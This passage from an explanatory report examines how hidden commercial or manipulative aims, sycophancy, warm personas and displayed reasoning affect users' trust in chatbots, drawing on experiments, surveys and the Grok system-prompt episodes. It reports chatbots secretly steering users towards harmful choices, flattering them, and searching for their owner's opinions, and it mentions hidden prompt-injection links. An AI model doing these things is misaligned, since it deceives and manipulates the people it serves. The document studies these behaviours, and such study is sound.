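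Keeping paid text out of answers also doesn't remove every commercial influence. Qiu and Mei describe "behavioral redirection", in which a system changes what the user does next. For example, a company that earns money from travel ads could train its chatbot to turn conversations about stress towards holidays. The company's interest would then shape the conversation even if no answer contained paid text and every ad was labeled. Qiu and Mei say evidence about these deeper forms of influence is fragmentary, and do not claim that any company is doing this.

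Sellers can also influence answers without paying the chatbot's maker. *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an industry that writes web pages, reviews and forum posts for chatbots to find and repeat. The industry's clients want their products to appear in answers, where no label marks them as promotion. The paper cites a Microsoft report of "Summarize with AI" links that contained hidden instructions to recommend particular companies. A chatbot without ads can still repeat promotional material from its sources, so a user who takes "no ads" to mean "no commercial influence" trusts it too much.

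### Public reaction

In a January 2026 Ipsos survey of 1,085 US adults, 63% said they would trust AI search results less if the results contained ads, according to EMARKETER's *Most consumers say ads would undermine the trust they're placing in AI*. Fortune's *Top pollster warns customers aren't sold on AI advertising* (2026) reports that nearly half of consumers think ads would undermine a chatbot's credibility, while 26% find AI ads helpful.

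People may object more strongly when they imagine ads inside the answers. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026), which proposes a way to insert such ads, includes an April 2025 survey of 48 people. Thirty-one called ads in a chatbot's responses unacceptable and two called them acceptable, although more than half expected to see them within a year. The most common worry was about trust and objectivity, including ads that people might not notice. The sample is far too small to represent the public.

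Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* concludes more optimistically that the vast majority of consumers will accept some ads in exchange for a free service, depending partly on whether they believe the answers remain unbiased. Forrester polled 409 members of its own online community in the United States, Britain and Canada and did not weight the results to match the population. Its conclusion doesn't contradict the Ipsos result, since people can trust a service less because of its ads and still accept them to avoid paying.

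OpenAI reported in March 2026 that its pilot of ads in ChatGPT had "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and that few people dismissed the ads. It gave these results as a reason to expand to Canada, Australia and New Zealand, but didn't say in the update what the metrics were. If they record how often people return to ChatGPT, they measure use, which can continue after trust has fallen. The low dismissal rate may mean only that people ignored the ads. The update also came only weeks into the pilot, and OpenAI has an interest in reassuring both users and advertisers.

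The Ipsos survey has the opposite weakness, because respondents had to predict how they would react to ads. They may have pictured something worse than a labelled box below an answer, or they may get used to the ads. OpenAI could resolve much of this uncertainty by showing ads to a random half of its free users and publishing how each half answered the same questions about trust.

Schneier on Security describes widespread speculation among users who believe they have seen paid placements in ChatGPT's answers, beyond the advertising OpenAI admits to. The line below the Volkswagen ad is meant to reassure them, but users who doubt the company cannot check it from inside the conversation.

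## What does hiding a goal do to trust, before and after it comes out?

Most people who talk to a chatbot with a hidden goal keep trusting it, because they notice nothing wrong. When they learn of the goal, they think much worse of the chatbot's intentions, though some still plan to follow its advice. Economic theory suggests that hiding a goal should rarely work, because people should become suspicious of a company that stays silent.

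### Why silence should count as bad news

The argument comes from disclosure theory, the branch of economics that studies when people reveal what they know. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version in 1981. Economists call the process the argument describes unravelling.

Suppose three developers sell similar chatbots, and we score from 0 to 1 how well each developer's aims fit its users' interests. The scores are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. Users know the three scores but not which developer has which. Each developer can either prove its score or say nothing.

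1. If all three say nothing, users can only assume the average, 0.6. The best developer deserves more than that, so it discloses its 0.9.
2. Users now know that the two silent developers have scores of 0.6 and 0.3, an average of 0.45. The middle developer deserves more than 0.45, so it discloses too.
3. Only one developer is still silent, and users know that its score must be 0.3.

In general, a developer with score v discloses whenever v exceeds E(v | silent), the average score users expect of a silent developer. Each time the best of the silent developers discloses, that average falls, which gives the next best a reason to disclose too. If this worked for AI, developers would disclose their aims without a law forcing them to, and users would trust each developer as much as it deserved.

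Developers must lose little or nothing by disclosing. If they lose the equivalent of 0.2 points, the best developer still discloses, because 0.7 is better than 0.6. But the middle developer would end up with 0.4, which is worse than the 0.45 it gets by staying silent. The loss can be in influence rather than money. For example, a campaign that admits its chatbot is trying to persuade people becomes somewhat less persuasive, even if its aim is good.

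Disclosure also has to be verifiable. If users can't check a score, the worst developer can claim 0.9 as easily as the best, so users learn nothing from the claim. Developers must also know their own scores, and users must know that they do. A bookshop knows whether it told its chatbot to promote certain novels, but it may not know what the trained model tends to pursue. If it says nothing about those tendencies, users can't tell whether it is hiding something or doesn't know, and a company with something to hide can take advantage of that.

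Finally, users have to be sceptical. Suppose half of them reason as above and the other half always assume that a silent developer is average. If the worst developer stays silent, users then give it an average trust score of 0.45, halfway between 0.3 and 0.6, which is 0.15 more than it deserves.

### How people treat silence in practice

Experiments suggest that many people are not sceptical enough when someone withholds information. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had pairs of people play a game. One player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could show it to a partner or say nothing. The partner then guessed the number and earned more for an accurate guess, while the player with the secret earned more for a high one. Lying was impossible and disclosure was free, so theory predicts that players would reveal almost every number. Players showed high numbers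 but often hid low ones, and many partners guessed too high when they saw nothing.

Partners grew more sceptical when they repeatedly learned the true number after guessing it. Chatbot users seldom get that kind of feedback. A customer who enjoys a sponsored novel never finds out that the chatbot would have suggested a different one without the sponsorship.

Readers also don't seem to distrust a text for not saying whether AI wrote it. In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Long, Oyewole and colleagues showed 1,500 US adults four health posts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Some posts said that AI had generated or edited them, some denied any use of AI, and some didn't mention it. On a seven-point scale, readers rated the posts that didn't mention AI 0.16 points more credible than those that disclosed it, and the posts that denied using it 0.23 points more credible than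 those that disclosed it. The difference between silence and denial could easily be chance. If readers had taken silence as a sign of AI use, they would have trusted the silent posts less than the denials, unless they thought the denials were worthless. But the study took place in December 2024, when readers may not have wondered whether the CDC used AI.

People may be even less suspicious of a machine than of a person who stays silent. Garvey, Kim and Duhachek (2023), in *Bad News? Send an AI. Good News? Send a Human*, found that customers reacted better to a disappointing offer when it came from an AI than when it came from a person. They were less inclined to attribute the AI's poor offers to selfishness or its good ones to kindness. Customers who react this way may overlook the company behind the software.

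People can believe that AI companies want more power, as most Americans in the CBS poll did, without knowing which of a chatbot's answers to doubt. A user may think that OpenAI wants power and still see no reason to question its chatbot's opinion of a fitness tracker.

### Conversations with a hidden aim

A chatbot with a hidden aim can change people's beliefs when giving everyday advice. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,035 people in the United States and Britain. Each participant chose an everyday question about money, health, work, privacy or relationships. They rated their belief in a related statement from 0 to 100, exchanged five to ten rounds of messages with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and rated their belief again.

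About two-thirds of participants talked to a chatbot with a hidden incentive to influence how much they relied on it, how hard they worked, how much personal data they shared, what they bought or which values they held. Each incentive had a harmful and a prosocial version. For example, a chatbot with the harmful reliance incentive might encourage a lonely user to depend on it and might play down support from friends, while one with the prosocial version would encourage her to seek that support.

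Participants' beliefs moved about 10 points towards the chatbot's aim when the aim was harmful. They did not reliably move towards prosocial aims, and the average shift was 1.4 points when the chatbot had no hidden incentive. Giving the chatbot details of the participant's personality and values made no clear difference. Individual answers had a standard deviation of about 22 points, so many people in the harmful-aim groups hardly moved or moved away from the chatbot's aim.

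Shen and colleagues also report an average shift of 5.83 points across all the hidden incentives, but their results for the separate groups average about 4.2 points. The two figures would match if the small shifts away from the prosocial aims were counted as shifts towards them. This discrepancy doesn't affect the result for harmful incentives.

Many participants probably already agreed with the prosocial statements, such as that friends matter more than a chatbot, so the chatbot had less room to change their views in ten minutes. The results therefore don't show that people are easier to lead towards harm than towards good.

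A smaller experiment comes closer to measuring trust. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 233 people considered either purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or emotional problems, such as a quarrel with a close friend. Every scenario had one good option and three harmful ones. For the tracker, the harmful options were a product that probably didn't exist, one with needless features that broke the budget, and one that looked cheap but required a subscription. Participants rated the options before and after talking to a chatbot for at least ten turns.

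One chatbot tried to help. Another had a secret scoring system that gave it 100 points for steering the person to a particular harmful option, 50 for either of the other harmful options and nothing for the good one. A third had the same aim and a list of manipulation techniques from psychology.

In the purchase scenarios, 61% of people who talked to the chatbot with only a hidden aim switched to a harmful option, compared with 28% of those who talked to the helpful chatbot. The paper's abstract gives 62% and 36%, but the gap is large in either version. In the emotional scenarios, the figures were 42% and 13%. Adding the list of techniques made the chatbot no more effective than instructing it to pursue the aim, so a company wouldn't need expertise in psychology to get these results.

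Most people still called the manipulative chatbots helpful. In the emotional scenarios, 86% said this of the chatbot with only a hidden aim, compared with 87% for the helpful chatbot. In the purchase scenarios, the figures were 87% and 98%. Some participants mentioned signs of ulterior motives without being asked about them. In the purchase scenarios, 13% did so when the chatbot had only the hidden aim, and 29% did when it also had the list of techniques. In the emotional scenarios, where people may not expect anyone to be selling something, the figures were 8% and 10%.

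These percentages understate suspicion, because participants might have had doubts they didn't mention. Calling a chatbot helpful is also not quite the same as trusting it. The decisions were hypothetical, so nobody lost money. Even so, these participants thought well of an adviser that had worked against them, so their opinion of it was poorly calibrated.

### Exposing a hidden aim during a conversation

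Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested what happens when people learn of a chatbot's hidden aim while it is still pursuing it. Their tool, DISARM, adds warnings to the chat window. After the chatbot's third reply, the tool warns that the chatbot could be manipulative, names the kind of pressure in its latest message and gives a short tutorial. From then on, it tags each manipulative reply. If the user opens a tagged reply, the tool highlights the relevant phrase, explains how it might influence the user and describes the hidden incentive behind it. A summary counts the tactics used so far.

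In the experiment, 488 Americans asked a chatbot for advice. The chatbot, based on Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, was secretly steering them towards something harmful. For instance, it might recommend high-risk decisions to someone who asked about managing money. A randomly chosen 238 participants saw the warnings, and the other 250 did not.

Participants' beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's aim without the tool and 3.3 points with it, a reduction of 78%. The difference of about 12 points has a 95% confidence interval from 7.9 to 16.3. Some of the remaining shift may have come from the first three replies, which participants read before any warning appeared.

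Both figures depend on the choice of topics. The researchers used eight statements that had produced large shifts in an earlier study by Shen and colleagues, several of whom also worked on this one. They offered participants the statements they believed least and were least confident about. A chatbot would probably change people's views less on subjects they knew well.

Participants also rated the chatbot and its advice before the researchers revealed anything further.

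| Rating (1 to 7) | Without DISARM | With DISARM | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust that it had good intentions | 5.02 | 3.51 | 0.84 |
| Ethical | 4.59 | 2.81 | 0.85 |
| Reliable | 4.78 | 3.23 | 0.78 |
| Capable | 5.09 | 4.09 | 0.52 |
| Plan to act on some of the advice | 4.24 | 3.23 | 0.52 |

People who saw no warnings tended to trust the intentions of a chatbot that was trying to harm them. The warnings reduced trust in its intentions and ethics more than trust in its competence, as one would expect from Mayer and colleagues' three grounds of trust, since a manipulative adviser can still know a lot about investing.

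Plans to act on the advice fell less than trust in the chatbot's intentions. Some participants may have found the advice sound despite distrusting its source, and others may have found it hard to give up a plan they had just worked out. The researchers asked about plans but did not check whether anyone followed the advice.

Participants' confidence in their beliefs rose by about 11 points on a 100-point scale, both in the group that received the warnings and in the group without the tool. Participants without the tool therefore became more confident while moving towards a belief that the chatbot was secretly promoting.

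Few people challenged the chatbot's motives, even with the warnings on screen. In the group that saw the warnings, fewer than 5% of messages did so, and about 40% showed no resistance. People were about six times as likely to argue with what the chatbot said, for example by explaining that its suggestion didn't suit them. Those who resisted least moved furthest towards its aim. This doesn't prove that arguing protected anyone, since people who are hard to persuade probably argue more.

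As in the political experiment, some participants may have resisted because they guessed the researchers expected them to. The researchers also tested the notice, tags, explanations and summary together, so a much simpler warning might have worked nearly as well.

#### Trust in other AI systems

The experience also lowered participants' opinion of AI assistants in general, which they rated before the conversation and again after the researchers revealed the hidden aim. Agreement that AI assistants are honest about what they are trying to do fell from 5.03 to 4.52 without the tool and from 4.83 to 4.26 with it. Both groups also became less comfortable acting on an AI's advice without checking it. Agreement that AI assistants have their users' best interests in mind fell clearly only in the group with the tool, from 4.61 to 4.18. The change in the group without it, from 4.60 to 4.54, could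 be chance.

Whether this fall in trust made people better calibrated depends on what they believed before. Participants learned that a company could easily build a chatbot that misleads its users, which is a good reason to check advice more often. But they didn't learn how often companies do this, and someone who now rejects good advice from an honest chatbot is worse off. Every chatbot in the study had a hidden aim, so we can't tell how much of the fall came from being manipulated and how much from reading about manipulation.

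#### What the tool knew that users don't

DISARM detected manipulation by reading a plan the chatbot wrote before each reply, rather than from the conversation itself. The plan named the tactic and incentive the chatbot would use. People using a real chatbot have no access to anything like this plan, and a company that wanted to hide an aim would have no reason to provide it.

The researchers tried to identify the tactics from the text alone but gave up. Two of them independently labelled 100 replies, and their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was between 0.35 and 0.49, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. An AI classifier's agreement with them was at most 0.11. The experiment therefore shows how much accurate warnings could help, and warnings from available tools would probably help less.

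False alarms could do damage. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, an unreliable warning about political bias made ChatGPT less persuasive when it was correcting mistakes. A tool that wrongly flagged an honest doctor's chatbot might make good medical advice less persuasive too. One alternative is to estimate how much a conversation is likely to change someone's views, without naming the tactics. When Shen and colleagues asked four AI models to do this, the models' predictions correlated with the actual changes at 0.38 to 0.46, which is well above chance but too weak for judging a single conversation.

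### Learning early or late

Long and colleagues compared disclosing AI authorship at the start with hiding it and being found out. In one version of their experiment, people read CDC posts with no mention of AI, then read that, according to news reports, the agency had been using AI to make posts like these and had decided not to say so. The posts were existing CDC material, and as far as the researchers knew, no AI had generated them.

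Early disclosure barely changed how trustworthy people rated the CDC. On a seven-point scale, their average rating was 0.01 points below that of people who never heard about AI. Late revelation lowered the rating by 0.51 points (roughly d = 0.36). People also thought the agency was less transparent after a late revelation than after early disclosure, but early disclosure did not clearly make it seem more transparent than saying nothing did.

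Early disclosure also made people find the posts slightly less credible, by 0.18 points, and learn less from them. The paper describes the loss as 17% less information, but the published result appears to be a 17% reduction in the odds of a correct answer, which is a much smaller effect. If 79% of people would otherwise answer a question correctly, that reduction would lower the share to about 76%.

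In the late version, people learned all at once that the CDC used AI, that it had chosen to hide this, and that journalists had exposed it. Any of these could explain the fall in trust. Schilke and Reimann similarly found that exposure by someone else lowers trust more than an admission does, but their experiments were also about the use of AI rather than an AI's goals. People may forgive a health agency for not mentioning its use of AI more readily than they would forgive a chatbot for secretly working for an advertiser.

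Smith and colleagues' experiment gives some evidence about how trust depends on when people learn a chatbot's goal. All participants learned the goal after rating the chatbot's advice. Average willingness to act on the advice then fell from 4.24 to 3.63 among those who had seen no warnings, and from 3.23 to 2.81 among those who had. Even after both groups knew the goal, those who had learned it late were still more willing to act on the advice.

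This suggests that a late revelation does not fully undo the influence of a hidden goal. People who find out afterwards have to remember which claims to doubt, while people who see warnings can discount each claim as they read it. But the warned group also got more detailed information, so timing may not be the whole explanation. Participants didn't rate the original statement again after the revelation, so it is unclear whether the 15-point shift survived.

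A company might therefore lose trust through late exposure and still keep some of the influence it gained by hiding its goal. Suppose it would lose *a* points of trust by disclosing now and *b* points if someone exposed it later, and the chance of exposure is *p*. By hiding, it would lose *p* × *b* points on average, so hiding preserves more trust than disclosing when *p* < *a*/*b*. If it would lose 0.4 points through disclosure and 1.2 through exposure, for example, hiding preserves more trust when the chance of exposure is below one in three. In the CDC experiment, the agency lost almost no trust through early disclosure, so it would have little reason to hide its goal to protect trust. It would have more reason if it also counted the credibility and learning lost through disclosure.

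The bookshop experiment and Sabour and colleagues' results show that any one user is unlikely to notice a hidden goal. But a company with millions of users has to consider the chance that at least one of them notices and tells the others.

### Grok in 2025

In February 2025, users who asked Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, for its system prompt found an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI removed the instruction, and Igor Babuschkin, one of the company's founders, said an employee had added it without asking.

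On 14 May, Grok began answering unrelated questions on Musk's social network X with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said someone had changed the system prompt without authorisation to make Grok give a particular response on a political topic. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts, to stop employees from changing them without review, and to monitor the chatbot around the clock.

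The published prompts soon helped people track changes to Grok's instructions. In early July, outsiders could see a new line telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Days later Grok posted antisemitic messages, and outsiders could also see xAI delete the line. But the published prompts weren't enough to establish what had gone wrong, because xAI later blamed a separate update that had brought back outdated instructions.

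Publishing the prompt also couldn't reveal an aim that wasn't written in it. When xAI released Grok 4 that month, users noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. The programmer Simon Willison asked Grok which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, and saw it search X for Musk's posts. He found no instruction to do this in the system prompt. xAI said the model reasoned that it had no opinion of its own, so it looked for what the company or Musk had said. The company then changed the prompt to tell Grok not to rely on the stated beliefs of xAI or Musk.

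The February and May episodes concerned the operator's instructions, while Grok's search for Musk's views came from what the trained model pursued. An honest company could have published the whole prompt and still missed that Grok was searching for his views. Users discovered it because Grok displayed its searches.

Nobody ran an experiment on how these discoveries affected trust in Grok. X/xAI was among the four companies that American voters viewed negatively in the co/efficient poll of May 2026, but many of those voters probably had opinions about Musk unrelated to system prompts. xAI's decision to publish also came after an exposure, so users could read it as either a commitment to openness or damage control.

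### The disclosure experiments compared

None of the experiments randomly varied when people received the same information about a chatbot's goal, so the effect of timing is hard to separate from the effects of how detailed the information was and how harmful the goal was. The experiments also measured different outcomes. In the table, "influence" covers changes in belief, choices, learning and plans to follow advice, and "trust" covers what people said about the chatbot or its maker.

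| Experiment | What people learned | When | Change in influence | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | The chatbot's aim, methods and instruction to hide the aim | Before and during the conversation | Shift in opinion fell from 13.1 to 6.3 points | Warmth towards the chatbot fell from 64.5 to 59.5 out of 100 |
| Salvi and colleagues | The chatbot would promote some products, with a label on each | Before and during shopping | Share choosing a sponsored book fell from 61% to 56%, which could be chance | Not measured |
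| Tang and colleagues, GPT-4o version | Answers contained sponsored links | During the conversation | Not measured | Credibility fell compared with unlabelled ads but stayed above the version without ads |
| Smith and colleagues, with warnings | The chatbot's tactics and hidden aim | From its third reply | Shift in belief fell from 15.3 to 3.3 points; plans to act on advice from 4.24 to 3.23 out of 7 | Trust in its intentions fell from 5.02 to 3.51 out of 7 |
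| Smith and colleagues, without warnings | The chatbot's hidden aim | After the conversation | Plans to act on advice fell from 4.24 to 3.63 out of 7 | Trust in its intentions not measured again |
| Long and colleagues, early disclosure | AI had generated or edited the posts | With each post | Odds of answering a question correctly fell by about 17% | Trustworthiness of the CDC almost unchanged |
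| Long and colleagues, late revelation | The CDC had used AI and chosen not to say so | After all the posts | Not measured after the revelation | Trustworthiness of the CDC fell by 0.51 points out of 7 |

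## Can a warm persona or a persuasive presentation replace accountability?

A chatbot's manner can raise people's trust in it, though less reliably than designers hope or critics fear. But a pleasant manner is almost no evidence that the chatbot deserves trust, because a company with bad aims can make its chatbot just as pleasant. Accountability means that someone outside the company can find out what the system did and make the company answer for it.

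Suppose the bookshop names its chatbot Alex, gives it a smiling face and has it ask customers about their holidays. Publishers still pay for recommendations, and customers know no more about this than before. If they now trust the chatbot more, the shop has gained trust without disclosing anything or submitting to any check.

### Humanlike design

Making a chatbot seem more human doesn't reliably make people trust it more. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 3,500 people in ten countries. In the first, 1,100 people chatted with OpenAI's GPT-4o for about four minutes on everyday topics such as food. About 68% found it at least somewhat humanlike. When they explained their impressions, 32% mentioned the flow of the conversation and 23% the speed of its replies. Hardly anyone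 mentioned consciousness or morality.

The second experiment had 2,400 participants, 400 each in the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil. The researchers made four versions of the chatbot by switching two sets of features on or off:

- **Design.** The humanlike version had a human emoji and a local equivalent of the name Alex. It wrote informally, and its replies varied in length and speed.
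- **Sociability.** The sociable version expressed warmth and empathy, asked follow-up questions and adapted to the user's style.

People rated the version with both sets of features 0.39 points more humanlike than the version with neither, on a five-point scale. They then played a trust game for real money. Each player had 100 points and could send any number to the AI. The researchers tripled the points sent, and the AI chose how many to return. Before deciding, players read that the AI was trying to maximise its own points and that nobody knew how it would choose.

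Players sent almost exactly the same amount to the most humanlike AI as to the least humanlike one (d = 0.002). An equivalence test ruled out a difference as large as d = 0.2. The humanlike design did make people write more messages (d = 0.25), so it increased their use of the chatbot but not their willingness to depend on it.

The players knew the AI's goal and could see that it conflicted with their own, which may be why its manner made no difference. Even when Alex was friendly, it was still after their points. But every player read the same description of the goal, so we can't tell whether the persona would have mattered if the goal had stayed hidden. A follow-up could test this by describing the goal to only half the players.

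The effect on self-reported trust varied by country. The humanlike features raised trust in Brazil. In Japan, trust fell when the chatbot had the humanlike design without the added sociability. The researchers call these results exploratory, and caution is warranted because only about 100 people per country used each version, enough to detect effects of about d = 0.4 but not smaller ones. The researchers also made 108 estimates, covering three versions, six outcomes and six countries, and about five of those would look significant by chance alone.

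The combined result for all six countries is firmer, but it comes from a few minutes of small talk. Someone who has confided in a companion chatbot every night for a year might respond differently. Three of the four researchers work for Google, and the fourth did this research there. Their conclusion that humanlike design isn't inherently risky suits a company that sells chatbots, although they say Google had no part in designing the study, and they have published the data.

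### Warmth and agreement

A warm tone can make a chatbot less persuasive. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) asked 407 people in Britain to decide whether an imaginary city should set aside money for the risks of a new flood barrier. Experts recommended doing so, and a chatbot then gave everyone the same counterarguments in different styles. The warm version added greetings, emojis and praise such as "Great question". The personalised version explained the arguments through analogies with the participant's job, studies or hobbies.

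The neutral chatbot reduced people's confidence in the experts the most. Adding only warmth or only personal analogies weakened this effect by about 7 points on a 100-point scale. A chatbot with both reduced confidence roughly as much as the neutral one. Neither feature clearly changed how much people trusted the chatbot or how many followed its advice. With every version, 54% to 60% of the people who had first approved the budget later rejected it.

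Yazan and colleagues suggest that participants may have seen praise and personal touches as attempts to persuade them, which fits Friestad and Wright's account of persuasion knowledge. They didn't test this, and the separate effects of warmth and personalisation were no longer significant once they adjusted for the length and readability of the answers. Their neutral chatbot was also fairly friendly, with an average warmth rating of 4.49 out of 7, so the experiment compares an ordinary chatbot with an effusive one, and a cold chatbot might have done worse.

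Trust and behaviour also diverged in the study. Participants who rated their knowledge of AI more highly trusted the chatbot's competence less but were more likely to follow its advice.

Agreement has a clearer effect on trust than tone does. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The system prompt instructed the chatbot to treat the person's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable for about half of the participants, and as unreasonable and morally unacceptable for the rest.

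People whose chatbot took their side rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. According to the preprint of the same work, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, their moral trust in the chatbot, which covers qualities such as truthfulness and integrity, was 9% higher. Their trust in its performance was 8% higher, and they were 13% more inclined to use it again. Some described the chatbot as "objective" or "fair", although it was instructed to take their side whatever they had done. People whose chatbot criticised them used such words about as often.

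The comparison probably exaggerates how much flattery increases trust. Neither chatbot judged the conflict on its merits, and a participant would have had good reason to trust a chatbot less if it condemned her for a reasonable decision. A third group with an impartial chatbot would have separated the appeal of flattery from annoyance at unfair criticism.

Another of the experiments varied agreement and friendliness separately. Its 804 participants imagined being in a dilemma and read an AI's verdict on their conduct. A friendly tone didn't affect how far they thought they were in the right. Judging by the published coefficients, though, it raised moral trust by about 0.4 points on a scale from 0 to 7 when the AI criticised them. Agreement raised moral trust by about 0.6 points when the tone was machine-like. An AI that was friendly and also agreed did no better than one that did only one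 of these. A company could therefore gain some trust for an honest, critical chatbot by making it friendlier, without making it flatter anyone.

Ordinary chatbots also flatter people without such instructions. Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models 2,000 posts from an online forum where people ask strangers whether they behaved badly. Forum users had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post, but the models took the writer's side 51% of the time on average. The researchers finished these tests in August 2025, so newer models may flatter less, or more subtly.

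### Warning people about flattery

Telling people about a chatbot's sycophancy lowers their trust a little but may not protect them from it. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real conflict with the same kind of flattering chatbot. One group saw no label, while the others saw a banner throughout the conversation. One banner said only that the chatbot was an AI. Another added that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and a third also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being.

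The banner that only identified the chatbot as an AI had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured. The table shows the effects of the two warnings compared with no label, expressed as Cohen's d.

| Outcome | Warning about flattery | Warning about flattery and its harms |
|---|---|---|
| Moral trust | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in performance | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Perceived objectivity | −0.11 | −0.11 |
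| Likelihood of using it again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief that one was in the right | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | +0.06 | −0.01 |

Only the effects in the first four rows are statistically significant. Even the largest effect, a d of 0.18, is small. If the answers follow a bell curve, there is about a 55% chance that a random person who saw no label would report more moral trust than a random person who saw the warning.

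People who saw the warnings still felt just as understood, validated and cared for as those who saw none. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues suggest that flattery may work through this feeling, which the warnings didn't change. They also suggest that people may accept that chatbots flatter others but doubt that they are being flattered themselves. For example, a woman who has just described a quarrel with her sister can believe the warning and still think the chatbot is right about her quarrel.

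The paper's title is somewhat stronger than its evidence. Before the experiment, the researchers chose d = 0.15 as the smallest effect worth detecting. In three of the four comparisons in the last two rows, the confidence interval includes a benefit larger than that, so the warnings may have helped slightly. The fall in trust was also not much larger than the change in people's belief that they were right, and part of that difference could be due to chance.

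The wording may matter too. The banner describes what the chatbot "may" do, so readers still have to work out whether it is flattering them now. In the experiment by Smith and colleagues, warnings that pointed out specific manipulative replies and explained their aim removed most of the chatbot's influence. Nobody has tested both kinds of warning on the same flattering chatbot, but the comparison suggests that people need to know which statements to doubt.

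### Displayed reasoning and tone of voice

Many chatbots now show a version of their reasoning before they answer. This looks like transparency and could help people notice mistakes, but *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) found that seeing the reasoning made people agree with an AI more often, even when they knew it lacked an important fact.

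In the experiment, 752 participants predicted which job candidates an employer would hire. They earned money for correct answers and could study ten past decisions. For each candidate, they made a prediction, saw the AI's recommendation and then made a final choice. During the first 20 rounds, participants and the AI both had ratings of each candidate's education and experience. Participants then received a third rating, for personality fit, which had the largest influence on the correct answer. The instructions made clear that the AI did not have this rating.

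| Measure | No reasoning shown | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the AI, after people received the extra rating | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from the extra rating | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

People relied on the AI less once they had more knowledge than the AI, but they adjusted less when they could see its reasoning. The increase in agreement from 77.3% to about 81.5% is less than one extra decision in 20. Longer reasoning didn't produce more agreement than a short version, so people may have responded more to the presence of reasoning than to its quality.

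Chen and colleagues conclude that seeing the AI's reasoning caused people to underuse what they knew. That is probably right, since the AI could not have taken the extra rating into account. However, the smaller gains in accuracy don't prove that people made worse decisions in the second half. Seeing the reasoning had already modestly improved their accuracy in the first half, when it made sense to defer to the AI, so they had less room to improve.

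Chen and colleagues point out that experts might react differently. A manager who has interviewed the candidates herself might hold on to her own judgement more firmly, or she might defer more if the reasoning used the jargon of her field. The reasoning on the screen may also differ from the process that produced the answer, which this experiment didn't address.

A system can instead make its uncertainty visible. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) showed 19 people ten answers to the same question instead of one. They found no significant effect on trust, which is unsurprising with so few people. Some participants took similar answers as a sign that the model was reliable, although a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

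Voice can also persuade. *Speech Melody Matters*, by Fischer, Niebuhr and colleagues, reports three studies of whether robots benefit from sounding charismatic, using robots that spoke with the speech characteristics of Steve Jobs or Mark Zuckerberg. A later study, *Charismatic speech features in robot instructions enhance team creativity*, cites work by Fischer and others as evidence that speech substantially affects how persuasive a robot is. It adds that charismatic speakers seem more competent, confident and passionate. But adjusting a robot's intonation does not make it more competent, and its voice gives no information about who programmed it or why.

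### What a friendly manner is evidence of

A signal is evidence of trustworthiness only if untrustworthy systems show it less often than trustworthy ones. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes this precise. Let T mean that a system is trustworthy, and S that it shows a certain signal:

P(T | S) = P(S | T) × P(T) / [P(S | T) × P(T) + P(S | not T) × P(not T)]

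P(T) is the probability we gave to the system being trustworthy before we saw the signal, and P(T | S) is the probability we should give afterwards. P(S | T) is the share of trustworthy systems that show the signal, and P(S | not T) is the share of untrustworthy systems that do.

Suppose, as an invented example, that half of all chatbots are trustworthy. A warm manner is common in both groups: 90% of the trustworthy ones have it, and so do 85% of the untrustworthy ones. A customer who meets a warm chatbot should then put the probability that it is trustworthy at

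0.90 × 0.5 / (0.90 × 0.5 + 0.85 × 0.5) = 0.51.

The warmth has raised the probability by about one percentage point. Now suppose that an independent audit passes 90% of trustworthy chatbots but only 20% of untrustworthy ones. For a chatbot that has passed, the probability is

0.90 × 0.5 / (0.90 × 0.5 + 0.20 × 0.5) = 0.82.

The next table uses the same illustrative numbers and adds a more suspicious customer, who initially thinks only one chatbot in five is trustworthy.

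| What the customer learns | Probability if she starts at 0.50 | Probability if she starts at 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot is warm | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| The chatbot is not warm | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| The chatbot passed the audit | 0.82 | 0.53 |
| The chatbot failed the audit | 0.11 | 0.03 |

Trustworthy chatbots are as likely to be warm as they are to pass the audit, so the audit is more informative than warmth only because untrustworthy chatbots usually fail it. If the company could choose a lenient auditor who passed 85% of untrustworthy chatbots, a pass would be no more informative than warmth.

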